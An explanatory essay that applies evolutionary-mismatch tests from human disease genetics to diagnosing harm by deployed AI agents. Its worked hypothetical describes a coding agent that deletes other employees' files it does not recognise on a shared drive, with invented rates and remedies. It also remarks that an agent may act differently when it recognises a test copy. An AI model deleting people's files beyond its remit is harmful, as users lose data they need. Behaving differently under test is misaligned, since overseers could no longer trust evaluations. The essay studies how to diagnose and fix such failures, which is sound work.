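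The answer probably differs between AI systems. Pope's comparison fits well when developers reward a chatbot's answers directly, because they can inspect what they are rewarding. It fits less well when an agent writes its own rules after training and keeps the ones that help it complete its tasks. Its developers have then shaped how it learns but not what it learns, much as evolution gave people a taste for sugar and fat long before anyone made ice cream.

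## How to test a diagnosis of mismatch and what it changes

It is easy to suggest that a changed environment explains a harmful trait, and much harder to show it. Medical researchers have experience with this problem, because many diseases that are common today were rare for most of human history. Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, set out three criteria for attributing a disease to mismatch:

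1. The disease is more common or more severe in the new environment than in the old one.
2. A particular difference between the two environments accounts for this.
3. A molecular or physiological mechanism links that difference to the disease.

A disease that meets only the first criterion could have many causes. For example, it might be more common in cities because people there live longer or because they see doctors who diagnose it.

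### Evidence from human disease

Heart disease meets the first two criteria fairly well. People who live mainly by foraging, herding or growing their own food have very little of it, and their blood pressure and cholesterol rise little with age. Lea and colleagues treat such communities as the best available stand-in for ancestral humans, but warn that no living population is ancestral. Populations also differ in sanitation, medical care and age, so it helps to compare people within a single population whose way of life is changing. The Orang Asli, the Indigenous peoples of Peninsular Malaysia, now range from forest foragers to wage workers in towns. *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses* reports that women's average waist size varies from 68 to 93 centimetres between villages. Orang Asli who live nearer the capital, Kuala Lumpur, tend to have wider waists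 and more body fat.

Physical activity is probably one reason people in subsistence communities have less heart disease. They are active for 5 to 10 times as long each day as adults in industrialised countries, and exercise keeps arteries elastic and reduces inflammation. The few people in industrialised countries who are equally active have similarly low rates of heart disease. They may also be healthier in other ways, so this comparison could exaggerate the effect of exercise.

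It is harder to say how much each difference contributes. Watowich, Arner and colleagues (2026), in *Built environment is a key driver of cardiometabolic health*, studied 1,119 Orang Asli and about 3,700 Turkana, traditionally nomadic herders in the dry north-west of Kenya. They scored people's ways of life on ten scales and compared the scores with 16 measures of heart and metabolic health. Infrastructure, such as electricity, and bought possessions predicted health better than diet did. An electricity supply does not itself damage arteries, but the researchers suggest that it goes along with things they did not measure, such as lower physical activity, and with how long people have been part of the market economy. A factor can therefore predict well where a disease occurs without being the right thing to change.

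Few cases meet the third criterion at the level of genes. The ideal evidence would be a gene variant that natural selection favoured in the past and that improves health in the old environment but harms it in the new one. Biologists call this dependence on the environment a gene-by-environment interaction. Lea and colleagues know of only a handful of clear examples that fit the mismatch hypothesis.

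Some variants of the gene APOL1 protect people against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness. These variants are common in Africa, and among African Americans they raise the risk of kidney disease. Carriers in Africa may have a raised risk too, so this doesn't show that the American environment causes the kidney damage. But the variants could still be mismatched in the United States, where carriers have the added risk of kidney disease and no longer need protection from sleeping sickness.

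The other example is a variant of the gene CREBRF found in Samoans. It shows signs of past selection, and in cell cultures it reduces energy use and increases fat storage, which would have helped people survive periods of scarcity. Today it raises the risk of obesity by a factor of 1.3 but lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes by a factor of 1.6, so whether it does harm depends on the disease.

Recent genetic work has added suggestive evidence but no case as clear as APOL1. *Adaptations to water stress and pastoralism in the Turkana of northwest Kenya* (Lea, Caldas and colleagues, 2025) reports eight regions with signs of recent selection, based on 367 genomes from the Turkana and neighbouring groups. One region lies near STC1, a gene active in the kidney that responds to dehydration. Selection there would make sense, since 89% of the Turkana herders who had their urine tested were at least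 slightly dehydrated. Turkana who have moved to cities eat a very different diet. For instance, more than 90% of herders regularly consume blood, while none of the city dwellers do. The two groups also differ in two blood markers of kidney function. But the team has not identified the variant that selection favoured, and nobody has shown that it harms people in cities.

In *Divergent biological consequences of APOE isoforms across industrialized and non-industrial environments*, Watowich, Petersen and colleagues (2026) tested directly for an interaction. They studied APOE ε4, a gene variant that increases the risk of Alzheimer's disease. In industrialised countries, people with two copies have about 12 times the usual risk. Yet the variant is the original human one and remains common, possibly because it used to help people who had many infections and little food. They compared carriers and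 non-carriers among 1,105 Turkana and 861 Orang Asli, whose communities ranged from remote settlements to cities.

The variant raised cholesterol by similar amounts everywhere. Among the Orang Asli, carriers tended to have more white blood cells than non-carriers in rural places and fewer in urban ones, but the statistical evidence was weak, and the Turkana did not show this pattern. The study found that the variant had little effect on how many children women had, but it had less than a 30% chance of detecting a difference of half a child.

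An older result counts against the idea that such interactions are common. *Expression quantitative trait locus analysis for translational medicine* describes a survey of nomads, villagers and city dwellers in southern Morocco by Idaghdour and colleagues. At least a third of genes differed in activity between the groups. But at about 400 places in the genome where a common variant affects a gene's activity, the effect was the same in villagers and city dwellers.

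According to the review, disease can still depend on a combination of gene and environment, because illness may begin only above some threshold. Suppose a substance in the blood normally has a level of 100, a gene variant and city life each add 10, and people become ill above 115. The variant adds 10 wherever its carriers live, but only carriers in cities become ill. Researchers would find a large interaction if they counted sick people, but none if they measured only the substance.

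### The same tests for an AI model

Developers can adapt the three criteria into a procedure for an AI model that has done harm after deployment:

1. Run the model in its training conditions and in the conditions where it did harm, and score the harm in the same way in both.
2. Starting from the training conditions, change one feature at a time to find out which change produces the harm.
3. Train another model in the same way but with that feature varied, and compare the two models in both environments.
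4. Check that the original model can still do what it learned to do, both in the new conditions and after a return to the old ones.

The additional model has the same role as a different gene variant in the human studies. Lea and colleagues do not require the check on old abilities, but it is useful because a model that has lost its abilities may be damaged or may lack something it needs to work.

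Developers might train a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, in temporary folders that a program erases after each task. The agent earns points for working code and loses points if it deletes a file that someone still needs. Old files sometimes interfere with its work, so it learns to delete any file it does not recognise before it starts. Nobody needs these files, so it loses no points for deleting them. A company then uses the agent on a shared drive, where the files it does not recognise belong to other employees.

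The developers compare this workspace agent with two others. They train a "mixed" agent with the same rewards but set half its tasks on copies of shared drives. The "broken" agent is a copy of the mixed agent with a faulty file tool that sometimes deletes a different file from the one the agent named. The table gives invented figures for how often each agent deletes a file that someone still needs.

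| Agent | Disposable workspace | Shared drive | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace agent | 1% of tasks | 13% of tasks | 12 points |
| Mixed agent | 1% | 3% | 2 points |
| Broken agent | 11% | 13% | 2 points |

On the shared drive, the workspace agent and the broken agent do equally badly, so the company could not tell them apart from the number of lost files. The results from the workspace separate them. Let h(A, E) be the rate at which agent A does harm in environment E. The interaction between agent and environment, with the mixed agent as the comparison, is

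I = [h(A, shared) − h(A, workspace)] − [h(mixed, shared) − h(mixed, workspace)].

For the workspace agent, I = (13 − 1) − (3 − 1) = 10 percentage points. The move harms its performance much more than the mixed agent's. For the broken agent, I = (13 − 11) − (3 − 1) = 0. Its tool adds 10 points of harm in both places because the fault does not depend on whose files are in the folder.

But an interaction alone does not establish a mismatch. Suppose a file deleted by mistake is more likely to matter on a shared drive, and the broken agent does harm in 5% of workspace tasks and 15% of shared-drive tasks. Its interaction is (15 − 5) − (3 − 1) = 8 points, almost as large as the workspace agent's. But it does harm five times as often as the mixed agent in both environments. The repaired definition of mismatch requires comparing alternatives in each environment, and only the workspace agent passes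 this test, because it does no worse than the mixed agent in the workspace.

A file tool that failed only on network drives could produce the same figures as the mismatch. The developers would then have to look at individual deletions. If the tool deleted a different file from the one the agent named, the tool is at fault. Otherwise, they can investigate the agent's habit.

The developers also need to find out which feature of the shared drive matters. It is on a network, it holds many more files, and other people use those files. If moving the workspace to a network and filling it with thousands of unwanted files each leave the rate of harm at 1%, but adding a few files other people need raises it to 12%, then other people's need for the files matters. The developers should also start from the shared drive and restore one old condition at a time, because some features do harm only in combination.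 An agent might notice a colleague's name on a file in a small folder but overlook it among thousands of files.

All of this takes many test runs. With 50 runs for each of the four figures in the formula, the workspace agent's interaction of 10 points would have a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, so the true value could be zero. With 1,000 runs for each, the margin would be about 2.5 points. Chance also affects training, so training several agents of each kind would be better than relying on one pair.

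Finally, suppose the workspace agent writes working code about as often on the shared drive as in the workspace, and its rate of harmful deletions returns to 1% when the developers move it back. This would mean that the agent kept its old abilities and that the move did not damage it. Together with the other results, this would be strong evidence of a mismatch.

### What developers can test and outsiders cannot

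Developers have large advantages over biologists in testing for mismatch. They can start the same agent from the same point in both environments repeatedly, whereas nobody can raise the same person twice, once among herders and once in a city. They can train the alternative they want to compare, while biologists often have to find one in nature. They can also let an agent delete files on a copy of a drive without anyone losing data, but the agent may behave differently if it recognises the copy as a test. Training conditions can also be hard to reproduce if they included human ratings or an outside service that has since changed.

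Outsiders usually cannot complete the procedure. The company that uses the agent can change features of its own drive one at a time to see which matter. But if it does not know the training conditions, it cannot tell whether the agent was already doing the same harm in training, in which case the reward may have been badly chosen. It could use an empty temporary folder as a stand-in for the training workspace, much as medical researchers use subsistence communities as a stand-in for ancestral humans, but the folder might differ from the original workspace in important ways.

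The company also cannot train a mixed agent. It could test another developer's agent, but the two agents would differ in many ways besides whether their training included shared drives. If the developer has published the model's weights, outsiders can examine its internal activity and train it further. Further training can show whether the habit is easy to remove, but not what the agent would have learned if its original training had been more varied.

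### Remedies

The table shows how five remedies would work for the workspace agent, the broken agent and a third agent, whose developers trained it on shared drives but never penalized it for deleting other people's files. This third agent, in the last column, got its habit from a badly chosen reward.

| Remedy | Mismatch | Faulty tool | Badly chosen reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the old conditions by giving the agent a disposable copy of the drive | Works | Protects the originals, but the agent still loses files it needs | Protects the originals |
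| Alter the cue by marking each file with its owner's name | Works if the agent responds to the mark | Does not help | Probably does not help |
| Retrain on varied conditions | Works | Does not help | Works only if the reward changes too |
| Restrict use by blocking deletions on the drive | Works, but the agent can no longer tidy up | Works if the drive itself enforces the block | Works, with the same loss |
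| Repair the file tool | Does not help | Works | Does not help |

Restoring the old conditions to cure a mismatch can sacrifice the benefits of the new ones. Gurven and Lieberman (2020), in *WEIRD bodies*, warn that ancestral environments do not necessarily promote health, because natural selection favours health only as far as it helps reproduction. Life expectancy at birth among hunter-gatherers is only about 30 years, and infections and other illnesses cause most deaths in subsistence populations. Similarly, an agent that works only on a private copy of the drive can't easily collaborate with people who are changing the originals.

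It is often better to restore only the feature that matters. Gurven and Lieberman report some success in treating inflammatory bowel disease by giving patients intestinal worms, which used to live in most people and help regulate the immune system. But a plausible imitation of the past can also fail. Morris describes a proposal to use certain oral contraceptives to reduce women's number of menstrual cycles, and with it their risk of breast cancer, towards the levels in foraging societies. Another researcher replied that the evidence does not support this use.

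Changing the cue can take little work, as adding white borders to solar panels did, but it helps only if the harmful trait responds to a cue. An agent that deletes unfamiliar files without reading their names would not notice an owner's name in the filename, so developers should test whether adding the name stops the deletions before relying on it. Retraining can remove the habit but may create new problems. The agent might become reluctant to delete anything and leave files that cause its programs to fail, so developers should also check how it performs in the old workspaces.

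Sometimes the easiest option is to leave both the trait and the environment alone and treat the consequences. People with dark skin who move to places with less sun may not make enough vitamin D, and *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* notes that dietary supplements easily correct this. Similarly, backups of the shared drive would make lost files recoverable, whatever caused the deletions.

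The diagnosis makes little difference on the first day, when the company can block deletions and restore the files from a backup without knowing the cause. It matters a great deal after that, when the company has to decide whether to retrain the workspace agent or replace the file tool, because the wrong choice would leave the cause in place. The diagnosis also suggests where else to look for trouble. An agent that deletes whatever it does not recognise may also delete records in a shared database, while a faulty file tool makes any other agent that uses it a risk.

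### Mismatch as a guide to what to try

Morris argues that mismatch hypotheses can lead researchers to useful treatments even when they are wrong as evolutionary explanations. If a disease seems to depend on the environment and people in foraging societies do not seem to get it, researchers can narrow the possible causes by starting with the features of modern life that are newest in evolutionary terms. They do not first have to prove that the disease reduces fitness, which may take longer than finding a treatment.

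Morris defends this method by comparing it to ordinary epidemiology, in which researchers can begin with an association and then test possible mechanisms. For example, people who eat more red meat have more heart disease, but saturated fat did not seem to explain the association. Researchers then proposed that gut bacteria turn carnitine, a compound in red meat, into something that promotes the disease. Morris thinks researchers can use an evolutionary hypothesis in the same way.

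This works for AI too. Suppose the company suspects a mismatch because the deletions began when it moved the agent to a shared drive. Its engineers test what changed in the move, starting with the network, and discover that the file tool selects the wrong file when the connection is slow. The problem was a malfunction, not a mismatch, but they found it by testing the mismatch hypothesis.

Morris expects the method to fail when a new but irrelevant feature distracts researchers from the real cause. This is a serious risk with AI models, which meet something new in almost every task. The method also doesn't help if nothing relevant has changed, as with a badly chosen reward. Developers can reduce both risks by running the model in its training conditions before they look for differences. If the model does just as much harm there, the new environment is probably not the cause.

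Morris also distinguishes explaining why a disease is common from explaining why a particular person has it. The workspace agent does harm in 13% of tasks on the shared drive, and the mixed agent does so in 3%. The mismatch explains why the workspace agent's rate is so high, but an employee who has lost a file cannot conclude from these figures alone that the agent's habit was responsible.

### Is "deployment shift" enough?

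An engineer might object that the idea of deployment shift already covers everything useful in a diagnosis of mismatch, since engineers can compare training data with data from use, change one feature at a time and retrain on more varied examples without knowing any biology. The objection is fair when applied to the tests, which are ordinary experimental practice. Developers who have completed them will know what to fix, whatever they call the problem.

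An agent with a harmful habit and an agent whose file tool fails on network drives can lose the same number of files after the same shift, but the first needs retraining and the second needs its tool repaired.

A diagnosis of mismatch also has to name the habit, the missing feature of the old environment that made the habit safe, and a better alternative. An engineer could ask for the same three things in a report on deployment shift, which would then lead to the same remedy. The word "mismatch" is useful mainly when people would otherwise stop after finding that the environment had changed.
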